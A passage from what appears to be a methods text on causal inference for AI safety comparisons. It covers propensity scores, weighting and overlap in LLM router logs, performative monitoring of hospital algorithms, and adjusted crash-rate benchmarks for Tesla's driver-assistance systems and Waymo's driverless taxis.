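The studies that used insurance records to imitate drug trials matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and hardly any two patients are alike on all of them. Conversations with an AI system raise the same problem once an analyst records the topic, the user's age, the length of the request and the tools available. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, and most would contain conversations with only one of the two models being compared, or with neither.

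The usual solution is the propensity score, the probability that a case goes to one system and not the other, given its recorded features. For a conversation with features x that could go to Model A or Model B, it is

e(x) = P(A | x)

Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proved in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* that groups of cases with the same score are comparable on their recorded features, even if the individual cases differ. Suppose 1,000 conversations about tax and 500 about grief all have a score of 0.3. Model A receives about 30% of each topic (300 tax and 150 grief), and Model B receives the rest (700 and 350). Both models receive about two tax conversations for every one about grief, so differences between the topics cannot distort a comparison within this group.

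The comparison measures a causal effect only if no unrecorded factor affects both the choice of model and the outcome. Among conversations with the same recorded features, the choice must be unrelated to what would have happened with either model. There must also be overlap, meaning that every kind of conversation has some chance of going to each model (0 < e(x) < 1). Analysts can look for failures of overlap in their logs, but they need other methods to find unrecorded common causes.

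### Matching, stratification and weighting

Matching takes each case in one group and pairs it with a case in the other that has a similar score. It works best with a large pool of possible matches. In simulations that Rosenbaum and Rubin report, where the two groups started one standard deviation apart, matching removed 67% of the bias when the pool was twice the size of the treated group and 90% when it was four times the size.

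Stratification sorts cases into a few bands by propensity score and compares the groups within each band. Rosenbaum and Rubin used it on 1,515 heart patients, 590 of whom had bypass surgery while the rest took drugs. Each patient had 74 measurements from before treatment, and the surgical and drug patients differed on all of them by about two standard errors or more. Rosenbaum and Rubin divided the patients into five bands of 303, in which the number who had surgery ranged from 26 to 234. Within the bands, the two groups were more alike on the 74 measurements than random assignment would have made them. But unlike random assignment, the bands cannot be relied on to balance features that nobody measured.

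Inverse probability weighting keeps every case and counts some more heavily than others. If Model A receives a quarter of the conversations of some kind, each one that it handles stands for four. Writing Y for 1 if a conversation had an incident and 0 if not, the weighted rate for Model A is

Σ [Y / e(x)] / Σ [1 / e(x)]

with both sums over the conversations that Model A handled. For Model B, 1 − e(x) replaces e(x).

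In the invented example of two models, Model A handled 100,000 of the 110,000 high-risk conversations and 900,000 of the 1,890,000 ordinary ones. The propensity score is therefore 0.909 for high-risk conversations and 0.476 for ordinary ones.

| Invented figures | High-risk | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity score e(x) | 0.909 | 0.476 | – |
| Model A's incidents | 200 | 18 | 218 |
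| Weight, 1 / e(x) | 1.1 | 2.1 | – |
| Model A's weighted incidents | 220 | 37.8 | 257.8 |
| Model B's incidents | 40 | 39.6 | 79.6 |
| Weight, 1 / (1 − e(x)) | 11 | 1.91 | – |
| Model B's weighted incidents | 440 | 75.6 | 515.6 |

Each weighted total estimates what would happen if that model handled all 2,000,000 conversations. The rates are 12.9 per 100,000 for Model A and 25.8 for Model B, the same as standardisation gave. Weighting adds nothing to standardisation when there are only two kinds of conversation, but it becomes useful when there are too many features to put in a table, because the analyst can estimate e(x) with a statistical model such as logistic regression.

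Large weights make an estimate less precise. Model B's 40 high-risk incidents each count eleven times, and they account for about 97% of the statistical uncertainty in its weighted rate. If the incidents are independent, the 95% interval is about 19 to 33 per 100,000 for Model B and about 11 to 15 for Model A.

### When one model gets every high-risk conversation

Now suppose the operator sends all 110,000 high-risk conversations to Model A. Their score is 1, and Model B's weight for them would be 1 divided by 0. If r is Model B's unknown rate in high-risk conversations, its rate over the full mix is

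0.945 × 4 + 0.055 × r = 3.8 + 0.055r

Model B would be safer than Model A overall if r were below about 166 per 100,000, and more dangerous if r were higher. The log contains no evidence about which side of that threshold r falls on, and more data from the same operator would not help.

Standard software may not warn the analyst. Model B's log contains only ordinary conversations, so the weighting formula runs without an error and returns an estimate of 4 per 100,000, compared with 12.9 for Model A. Model B would appear about three times as safe as Model A, although it is twice as harmful in every setting.

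Sending Model B a handful of high-risk conversations hardly helps. If it received 10 of the 110,000, each would have a weight of 11,000. About 96% of the time, none of the ten would contain an incident, and Model B's estimated rate would be 3.8. The rest of the time there would almost always be exactly one incident, and the estimate would be 554. The estimates would average out to the right answer over many repetitions, but an analyst has only one of them.

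### Trimming and overlap weights

Trimming removes cases with scores near 0 or 1. A common rule keeps only scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky warn in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016) that the results can depend heavily on the cutoff, and they cite an example in which this rule removed 90% of the cases. In the two-model example, the rule would remove every high-risk conversation, because each has a score of 0.909, but a cutoff of 0.05 would keep them all.

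Li and colleagues propose overlap weights, which weight each case by its probability of going to the other group. A conversation that Model A handled gets a weight of 1 − e(x), and one that Model B handled gets e(x). No weight can exceed 1, so a single rare incident cannot dominate the estimate. Conversations that always go to the same model get a weight of zero, and those about equally likely to go to either model count most. If outcomes are about equally variable in the two groups, no other weights of this general type give a more precise estimate in large samples.

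Trimming and overlap weights both change which conversations the estimate applies to. This matters when neither model is safer in every kind of conversation, as in the variation where Model A causes 8 incidents per 100,000 ordinary conversations instead of 2.

| Method (invented figures) | High-risk share of the conversations described | Model A, per 100,000 | Model B, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
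| Inverse probability weights | 5.5% | 18.6 | 25.8 |
| Overlap weights | 1.9% | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 | 0% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

An analyst could report that Model A is safer, that the models are equally safe, or that Model A is twice as dangerous, and each statement would be correct for the conversations it describes.

Li and colleagues give a practical as well as a statistical reason for using overlap weights. In medicine, the patients who could receive either treatment are often those whose doctors are unsure which to choose, and few people would consider switching every patient to a single drug. The same reasoning applies to an operator deciding where to send borderline requests, but not to a regulator considering whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawal would move all of that model's conversations, including the dangerous ones that count for little under overlap weighting.

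### Routers that record their probabilities

Researchers who study prescribing have to estimate the propensity score because nobody knows the exact probability that a doctor will choose a particular drug. An AI operator can record the true score if its router calculates a probability for each model on each request and then picks a model at random according to those probabilities. Unrecorded features of a conversation then cannot bias the comparison between models, because only chance determines which model is picked once the router has set the probabilities.

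Internet companies have used this idea for years under the name off-policy evaluation, which means using the logs of an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would have performed. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, applied it to the system that places advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They randomly varied the thresholds that determine which advertisements appear most prominently, so they could estimate the effect of other thresholds without trying each one. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes logs suited to this purpose, in which each entry contains the request, the decision, the probability of that decision and the result.

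For a router, let P be the logged probability of the model that answered a request, and P* the probability that a proposed router would have given it. The estimated incident rate under the proposed router is

(1/n) Σ Y × P* / P

over all n requests. If the proposed router always chose Model A, the ratio would be 1/e(x) for Model A's conversations and 0 for Model B's, which is inverse probability weighting again. But the formula also covers mixtures. If the scores in the original two-model example came from a randomising router, an analyst could ask what would happen if every high-risk conversation went to Model A and the ordinary ones were split equally. The answer is 277 incidents, compared with about 298 under the existing router.

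Bottou and colleagues also developed a way to handle poor overlap. They give a weight of zero to any case whose weight would exceed a limit, then add a range for what those cases might have contributed. When Model A receives every high-risk conversation, Model B's incident rate could be anywhere from 3.8 per 100,000, if all the missing conversations would have been harmless, to about 5,500, if all would have ended in incidents. The researchers report this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to a small sample. An operator can fix a small sample by collecting more data in the same way, but if the old rule rarely tried some option, the operator has to change how it collects data.

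Weights can grow quickly when a router chooses a model for each message. To estimate what would happen if Model A answered every message in a ten-message conversation, the analyst multiplies the ratios for all ten messages. If the router picks either of two models with equal probability each time, only one conversation in 1,024 goes entirely to Model A on average, and each of those conversations gets a weight of 1,024. Randomising once per conversation avoids this problem.

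### Learning routers from logs

Operators also use logs to train routers, and the old router's choices can bias this work too. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, train a router on logs that contain only the chosen model's result for each request. They assume overlap and no unrecorded common causes, and estimate how model t would have done on request x with

r_t(x) + [y − r_t(x)] / p(t | x)

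where r_t(x) is a prediction of the result, y is the actual result and p(t | x) is the probability that the old router chose model t. The second term applies only to requests that model t answered, and corrects the prediction by its weighted error. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because with enough data it gives the right average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. On two public benchmarks, the resulting routers did better than earlier methods, and ignoring how the old router had assigned requests made them substantially worse.

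A doubly robust estimate still requires overlap. If Model B never answered a high-risk request, there are no observed errors to correct the predictions for those requests, so the estimate for them depends entirely on how the predictive model extrapolates from ordinary requests.

Training a router can also remove the overlap that later analyses need. Tsiourvas and colleagues prove that one of their training methods leads the router to put all its probability on the model with the best estimated result. An operator who deployed that router unchanged would get logs in which each kind of request went to only one model. The router in *OrcaRouter* (2026) can either keep learning from new results or run in a frozen mode that only uses what it has already learned. If the frozen mode always picks the highest-rated model, its logs will have no overlap either. The router in *Learning to Route LLMs from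 Bandit Feedback* (2025) calculates a probability for every available model, so an operator who had it choose at random according to those probabilities, and stored them, would have the true propensity scores.

### Fixed rules and hidden inputs

Many routers and safeguards follow fixed rules. For example, a classifier gives each request a risk score, and every request above a threshold goes to another model, so those requests have no chance of reaching the original model. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) raises the same concern in medicine, where decision-support software and fixed treatment rules can leave some patients with no chance of receiving one of the treatments.

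A fixed rule can appear to leave overlap when it does not. Suppose an operator sends every request with a risk score above 0.8 to Model A and the rest to Model B, and the analyst has only a label that says "self-harm". Both models will have received conversations with that label, so the estimated propensity score will be safely between 0 and 1. But Model A received the more dangerous of those conversations, and weighting will still make it look worse than it is. If the analyst obtains the risk scores, the confounder is no longer hidden, but there is no overlap because each score determines which model received the request. With a fixed rule, any overlap comes from inputs that are missing from the analysis, and it is useful only if those inputs are unrelated to risk.

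*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to adjust for a router's choices. If the router randomises, they are enough as long as the operator also logs the probabilities. If it does not, the operator could at least list everything the software reads, such as account history or earlier flags, whereas no one can list everything that influences a doctor's choice of treatment. When users choose the model themselves, their reasons may not be in any log.

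### Conversation text as a source of features

Drug-safety researchers often lack details that would explain a doctor's choice, whereas an AI company may have the user's exact words. Adjusting for more features makes it more plausible that no common cause is missing. But D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that it also makes overlap harder to achieve. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that this happens because each extra feature makes the choice of treatment easier to predict. For example, if a conversation has ten independent features that each double the odds of it going to Model A, even odds become 1,024 to 1.

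Text can also reveal the treatment. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) studies cases where the treatment is part of the text, such as whether a product review is positive. An analyst may try to adjust for the kind of product by using a language model to convert the whole review into a list of numbers. These numbers will also encode words like "loved" and "hated", so they separate positive and negative reviews completely, and no positive review is similar enough to a negative one to compare.

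Neubrander and colleagues derive a limit on how much overlap can remain. Let R be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing the treatment from the numbers. If a case has a score between α and 1 − α, even the best guess is wrong with probability at least α, so the share of such cases cannot exceed R / α. For example, if a program guesses which model handled each conversation and is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of conversations can have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

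Their remedy is to remove the words that define the treatment before converting the text. They warn against removing everything that predicts the treatment, because common causes of treatment and outcome also predict it, and the analyst needs that information. In AI logs, the obvious candidates for removal are the model's own replies, which may be recognisable by their style, and any place where the user addresses the model by name. But if a fixed rule sends every message about suicide to Model A, editing the text cannot create a fair comparison on that subject.

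A milder problem arises when a text model produces propensity scores that are too close to 0 or 1. *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings* (2026) used temperature scaling, which pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, and found that larger gains in overlap went with larger gains in accuracy. This helps when the scores are wrongly extreme, but if a router really does send 99.9% of some requests to one model, it only hides the lack of overlap.

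### Turns that the model has influenced

Rosenbaum and Rubin require every feature in the score to predate the assignment, which rules out messages the user sends afterward. Suppose a router randomly sends 100,000 similar conversations to each of two models, and 2% of users are in crisis after Model A's first reply and 6% after Model B's. From then on, both models have incidents in 5% of crisis conversations and 0.1% of the others, so Model A has 198 incidents and Model B has 394. An analyst who adjusts for whether the user's second message shows a crisis will find that the models have the same incident rate in crisis conversations and the same rate in the others. The analyst will conclude that the models are equally safe, because the adjustment has removed the whole effect of Model B's worse first replies.

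When a router picks a model for each message, an analyst studying the next reply can use the earlier turns as features, because they were complete before the router picked the model for that reply. Earlier turns are not suitable features for studying what a model does over a whole conversation, so the analyst has to decide which effect to estimate before choosing the features.

### Algorithms that change the outcome they predict

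The most developed evidence on monitoring systems that influence their own results comes from hospitals, where, for example, a readmission algorithm's warnings prompt follow-up appointments. Such an algorithm's output affects a patient's propensity score, which is the probability of receiving treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* that these probabilities move closer to 0 and 1 as the algorithm improves. Weighting therefore works less well for better algorithms.

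In their study of hospital readmissions, Feng and colleagues compare three things a hospital could monitor. The hospital can monitor each one using either ordinary records, in which clinicians choose who gets a follow-up appointment, or data in which the hospital assigns appointments at random with known probabilities.

| What the hospital monitors | Assumptions with ordinary records | Assumptions with random assignment |
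|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of high-risk and low-risk predictions | Overlap and no unrecorded common causes | Overlap |
| The same accuracy within chosen groups of patients | Overlap and no unrecorded common causes | Overlap |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | No unrecorded common causes | Neither |

The two accuracy measures use inverse probability weights, so with ordinary records the hospital must first run a separate study of how clinicians respond to the algorithm. Checking for extreme predictions needs no weights, because it compares predicted and actual risk among patients who received the same treatment. However, an alarm from this check is harder to interpret, since it could come from a small group of patients or from an algorithm that was badly calibrated from the start.

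Feng and colleagues simulated twelve situations in which the algorithm suddenly became less accurate. Monitoring unadjusted accuracy detected the change fastest when it affected all patients, partly because the algorithm's apparent accuracy had already fallen once clinicians began acting on its predictions, but this method was among the slowest in some other situations. Of the methods that adjusted correctly, checking for extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting the change. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who received follow-up but slowed it when the change affected those who did not, because ordinary practice already supplied more data on patients without follow-up.

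Clinicians' trust in an algorithm can also delay detection of its deterioration. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) simulated monitoring that used only untreated patients. When the algorithm deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, greater trust substantially delayed the alarm, because clinicians treated nearly all of those patients and few remained to monitor. When the deterioration affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference. Similarly, an AI company that studies a model only on the requests its safeguards let through can be slow to detect deterioration that mainly affects the kinds of requests they block.

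### When a good intervention looks like a failing model

A prediction algorithm can appear to become less accurate because clinicians use its alerts to prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it raises an alert for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If clinicians treat all 100 and prevent 30 of these cases, only 10 patients will deteriorate, and the share of alerts that look correct will fall from 40% to 10%. A hospital that judged the algorithm by this figure might switch it off and stop preventing such cases.

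Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations. When the algorithm raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the share of correct alerts appeared about 65% lower than it really was, and the share of adverse outcomes that the algorithm had predicted appeared about 40% lower. Their correction for alerts is

true share correct = observed share correct − C / P(alert)

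where C is the change that the algorithm causes in the overall rate of bad outcomes. In the example, C is −30/1,000, or −0.03, and P(alert) is 0.1. The corrected share is 0.10 + 0.30, or 40%.

The correction recovered the true figures in the simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. That estimate again depends on having no unrecorded common causes. The correction also assumes that the algorithm affects care only through its alerts. The hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding the algorithm's output for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes hard to justify once the algorithm is part of standard care.

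The opposite error is also possible. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines algorithms that stay accurate while doing harm. For example, if doctors withhold a treatment from patients an algorithm predicts will die, and the treatment would have saved some of them, the deaths will make the algorithm look right.

Safety classifiers for chatbots can mislead their operators in the same way as the hospital alerts. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 conversations and sends them to a safer model. If 100 would have ended badly with the original model and the safer one prevents 80 of those outcomes, reviewers will find only 20 bad outcomes among the 1,000 flags. An operator who concluded that the classifier raised too many false alarms, and set it to flag fewer conversations, could bring back some of the prevented harm.

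## Crash rates of automated vehicles

Researchers who study automated driving can measure exposure in miles, and they have published a series of analyses that adjust crash rates for setting. Adjustment reduced the apparent safety advantage of Tesla's driver-assistance system and increased that of Waymo's driverless taxis.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the roads it drove on

Autopilot steers a Tesla and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes, one for cars with Autopilot on and another for manual driving with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) analysed the reports from July 2018 to March 2021 and found that the crash rate was on average 43% lower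 with Autopilot.

Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of manual miles. In another study, 3,500 American drivers had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways.

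Tesla did not publish crash rates by road type, so Goodall had to work backwards from the overall rate. Let p be the share of miles on freeways, f the freeway crash rate, and k the ratio between the rate on other roads and the freeway rate. The overall rate is then

R = p · f + (1 − p) · k · f

Solving for f gives both rates, which Goodall then applied to a national mix of 28% freeway miles. For the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The manual rate changed little, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had nearly the national mix. Across all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot looked slightly worse than manual driving.

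Goodall also adjusted for age. Fewer than 1% of Tesla owners in a survey were under 25, compared with 12% of American licence holders, and drivers that young crash about twice as often as average. Reweighting Tesla's drivers to match the national age mix raised their crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment affects comparisons with the general public but not the gap between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall had to assume the same ages for both.

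The remaining 10% depends heavily on k and would disappear if other roads were 2.3 times as dangerous as freeways instead of 2.0 times. Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, whereas Goodall's ratio came from a broader group of crashes. In the study of 3,500 drivers, airbag crashes were slightly more frequent on freeways, but there were only about nine such crashes. Tesla's figures for manual driving in 2025 imply a ratio of about 3.5, although Tesla classifies roads differently.

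### Who was driving when the car crashed

Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, maneuvers that are riskier than staying in a lane. Autopilot's record therefore contains more of the easy driving, even on a single road. Drivers also take over when they see danger, so someone has to decide whether to attribute a crash just after a handover to the system or to the driver.

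Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. The invented figures below show how much the choice of window can matter when the system and human drivers each cover 100 million miles.

| Crashes (invented figures) | Number | Five-second rule | 30-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on at impact | 40 | System | System |
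| Driver took over less than 5 seconds before | 10 | System | System |
| Driver took over 5 to 30 seconds before | 15 | Driver | System |
| Other manual driving | 60 | Driver | Driver |
| Total for the system | – | 50 | 65 |
| Total for drivers | – | 75 | 60 |

The system looks a third safer under one rule and slightly more dangerous under the other. The longer window also includes crashes that drivers caused themselves after a safe handover, so it is not necessarily fairer. Comparing whole trips on which drivers did and did not turn the system on would avoid the choice of window, much as counting by assigned agent does for coding tasks, but the trips would still differ in other ways.

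Crashes that happen under human control can also be counted against the automated system. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found five robotaxi crashes in which a remote human operator was driving. Tesla reported all five with its automated system engaged. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. An engineer measuring how well the software drives would need to separate these crashes, though a passenger choosing a taxi service would want to count them.

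### Tesla's claims in 2025 and 2026

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also handles city streets, but it still requires a supervising driver. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer said that a car using FSD was ten times safer. Reuters (2026) traced the figure to a comparison between Tesla's airbag crashes and federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, used airbag crashes for both groups in an analysis for Reuters, the ratio fell from ten to about three.

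Benedetti does not think that FSD is three times safer either. Teslas average 4.1 years old and American vehicles 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have safety features that older ones lack. The tenfold figure also included Autopilot's highway miles. Tesla removed those miles in November 2025 and lowered its claim to a sevenfold advantage, still using the towed-vehicle data. By November 2026, according to Motorhead, it was claiming a ninefold advantage in major collisions. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company also presented its published figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

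Tesla defends the towed-vehicle data as the closest federal match in severity to the crashes it counts. It also argues that the most direct comparison is with manually driven Teslas, which report crashes through the same equipment. Koopman agrees in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that this is the relevant baseline for judging whether turning FSD on improves safety. In Tesla's November 2025 figures, cars using FSD drove 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 5 million for manual Teslas with active safety features and 1.5 million for the average American vehicle. Cars using FSD therefore drove 1.8 times as many miles per major collision as the manual Teslas and 5.9 times as many as the average vehicle.

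Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, considers even the smaller figure unreliable because drivers probably use FSD on easier miles and a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, separates North American crashes and miles by road type, which makes it more useful than the headline claims. The figures below cover January to October 2025 and count crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint.

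| Type of road | FSD's miles | Manual miles | FSD crashes per 100 million miles | Manual crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 11.8 | 21.3 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 14.4 | 45.9 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 38.3 | 76.0 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 59.7 | 99.9 |
| All roads, crude | – | – | 20.0 | 50.7 |
| All roads, with FSD's road mix | – | – | 20.0 | 39.4 |

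The crude crash rate with FSD is 61% lower than the manual rate, and 49% lower after matching the mix of roads, so road type explains much less of FSD's advantage than it did of Autopilot's. But the dashboard mentions "potential selection effects" and describes the results as associations, not causal estimates, because Tesla could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Selection could explain all of the remaining difference only if manual miles were about twice as dangerous as FSD miles on the same types of road. Any real benefit would come from FSD and its supervising driver together.

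Tesla's reports also show that the share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. Motorhead argues that FSD has become less safe, since it now covers fewer miles per collision. But at the 2025 rates, the change in roads alone would raise the crude crash rate by about 7%, even if the software drove exactly as before.

Tesla's claims now extend to Europe. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres. As with the company's earlier claims, the difference could be due to the system or to where and when drivers turned it on.

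### Waymo's benchmarks

Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a human driver, so handovers from the car to a driver do not complicate the crash count. Deployment selection still occurs because Waymo decides where to offer the service and customers decide where and when to travel.

Waymo's researchers began with county benchmarks, dividing the number of human-driven passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles such vehicles drove on the county's roads, excluding freeways. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, then adjusted for where in each county the taxis went. They divided the counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculated

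B = Σ_s w_s · h_s

where w_s is the share of Waymo's miles in cell s and h_s is the human crash rate there. B estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as Waymo. It is a form of standardisation that uses Waymo's own mix of settings.

The analysis used 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024. Its adjustment raised the human benchmark for police-reported crashes in San Francisco by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The increase was 14% in the Phoenix area and 21% in Los Angeles. The adjustment made almost no difference to the Los Angeles benchmark for serious injuries.

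Adjusting for location had not always favoured Waymo. Most of its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment initially lowered the human benchmark and made Waymo look worse than the county comparison did. As the service expanded into riskier parts of the city, the adjustment began to raise the benchmark. A correction fixed in the early months would have become wrong even if the taxis' driving had not changed.

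The taxis also drove at riskier hours. In San Francisco, 40.5% of their miles fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% of human miles. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for time and place together, so they adjusted for time separately, using human mileage from 2016. That adjustment alone raised the benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed.

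*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used Inrix traffic data to match human driving to Waymo's by location, time and day together. On weekends, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average, depending on the place and crash severity. Human drivers with the same mix of locations and times as Waymo would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the crash rate of the overall population.

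| Outcome | Difference from humans, matched on location, time and day | Difference from humans, matched on location only |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo miles | 127 million, to September 2025 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Any injury | −82% (95% interval −77% to −88%) | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | −86% (−80% to −93%) | −82% |
| Serious or fatal injury | −90% (−78% to −100%) | −95% |

The right-hand column comes from safety data that Waymo publishes and regularly updates. The columns cover different periods, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of matching on time.

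Most of Waymo's advantage does not depend on the adjustment. With the overall human benchmark, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would have been between 69% and 75%. Autopilot's advantage, by contrast, mostly disappeared after adjustment.

The evidence is most limited for the most severe crashes. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths. The benefit also varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles. In the latest data, rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%, counting crashes regardless of which vehicle was at fault.

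### Criticism, replies and outside evidence

Everyone who wrote these benchmark studies works for Waymo. Academic journals have reviewed several of them, and the company publishes its mileage, crash lists and benchmark data so that others can repeat the calculations. Repeating the calculations would check the arithmetic and the choices of method but would not independently verify the mileage, which comes from Waymo.

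*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early outside comparison, used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark. Waymo had fewer crashes per million miles than these drivers, while Cruise had significantly more. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues object that ride-hail companies had no standard rules for reporting crashes and probably left out minor ones. If so, the human crash rate was too low, which would have made both Waymo and Cruise look worse against human drivers than they were.

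Waymo's researchers also criticise several earlier studies for mixing up crashes and crashed vehicles, which made automated vehicles look worse. In the United States in 2022, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's record counts each time one of its vehicles crashes, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

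*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles, which requires no mileage data. If one type falls by more than crashes as a whole, its share of all crashes must shrink. The results agree with Waymo's finding of large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But this method cannot show whether the total crash rate is high or low, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

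Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo's researchers raise the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This national estimate may not be accurate for every city. Without the correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82% lower. The airbag results don't include this correction and show a similar advantage for Waymo.

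Waymo's taxis sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The company replies that its injury count includes people outside the taxi, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Vehicle age could matter too, as it did for Tesla. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent models.

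The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that no public data separate out the mileage of sober or professional drivers. Its result therefore does not show that a Waymo is safer than a careful taxi driver. The benchmark also includes people driving in heavy fog and rain above certain thresholds, when the taxis stop operating. Chen and colleagues say that such conditions are uncommon where Waymo operates, but that they lack the data on human mileage needed to adjust for them.

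### What driving data have that other AI data lack

These comparisons were possible because a mile is the same unit of exposure for a person and a machine. Conversational systems have no equally natural unit. Chats may last two messages or two hundred, and people would need to agree on what human activity a chat replaces. The completed task is a better candidate for coding systems, but tasks vary enormously in size.

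Driving also has mandatory crash reports, and an airbag deployment means the same thing whether a person or software was driving. Developers of chatbots and coding agents have no comparable duty to report every minor incident. For many of these incidents, someone must also judge whether a reply was harmful or whether a task called for deleting a file.

The public record of human driving may be the hardest part of this comparison to reproduce for other uses of AI. States publish crash records and estimates of miles driven, which researchers can break down by place and, with more effort, by time. There is no equivalent record of how often distressed people receive harmful advice from friends or helplines, or how often engineers accidentally delete live data. Companies could compile the engineering figures from their own logs, which can record changes by people and by AI agents in the same way.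 But when distressed people talk to someone other than a chatbot, there is often no log.

Even in driving, some exposure data are reported voluntarily, because NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage. The agency describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. In a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as the data and methods behind their public safety claims.

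## When the difference in risk was not recorded

Crash records include the road and the hour, but logs of AI conversations often lack what matters most, such as how desperate a user was before the first message. Two groups matched on recorded features may still differ on unrecorded ones. Analysts sometimes hope that they won't, but Barrette, Higuera and Wherry (2024), in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*, call this assumption untestable and note that it has failed in realistic data.

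Some study designs don't require a record of these hidden risk factors. They use situations where something unrelated to risk decided which system people used, or they compare each user with the same user at another time.

### Instrumental variables

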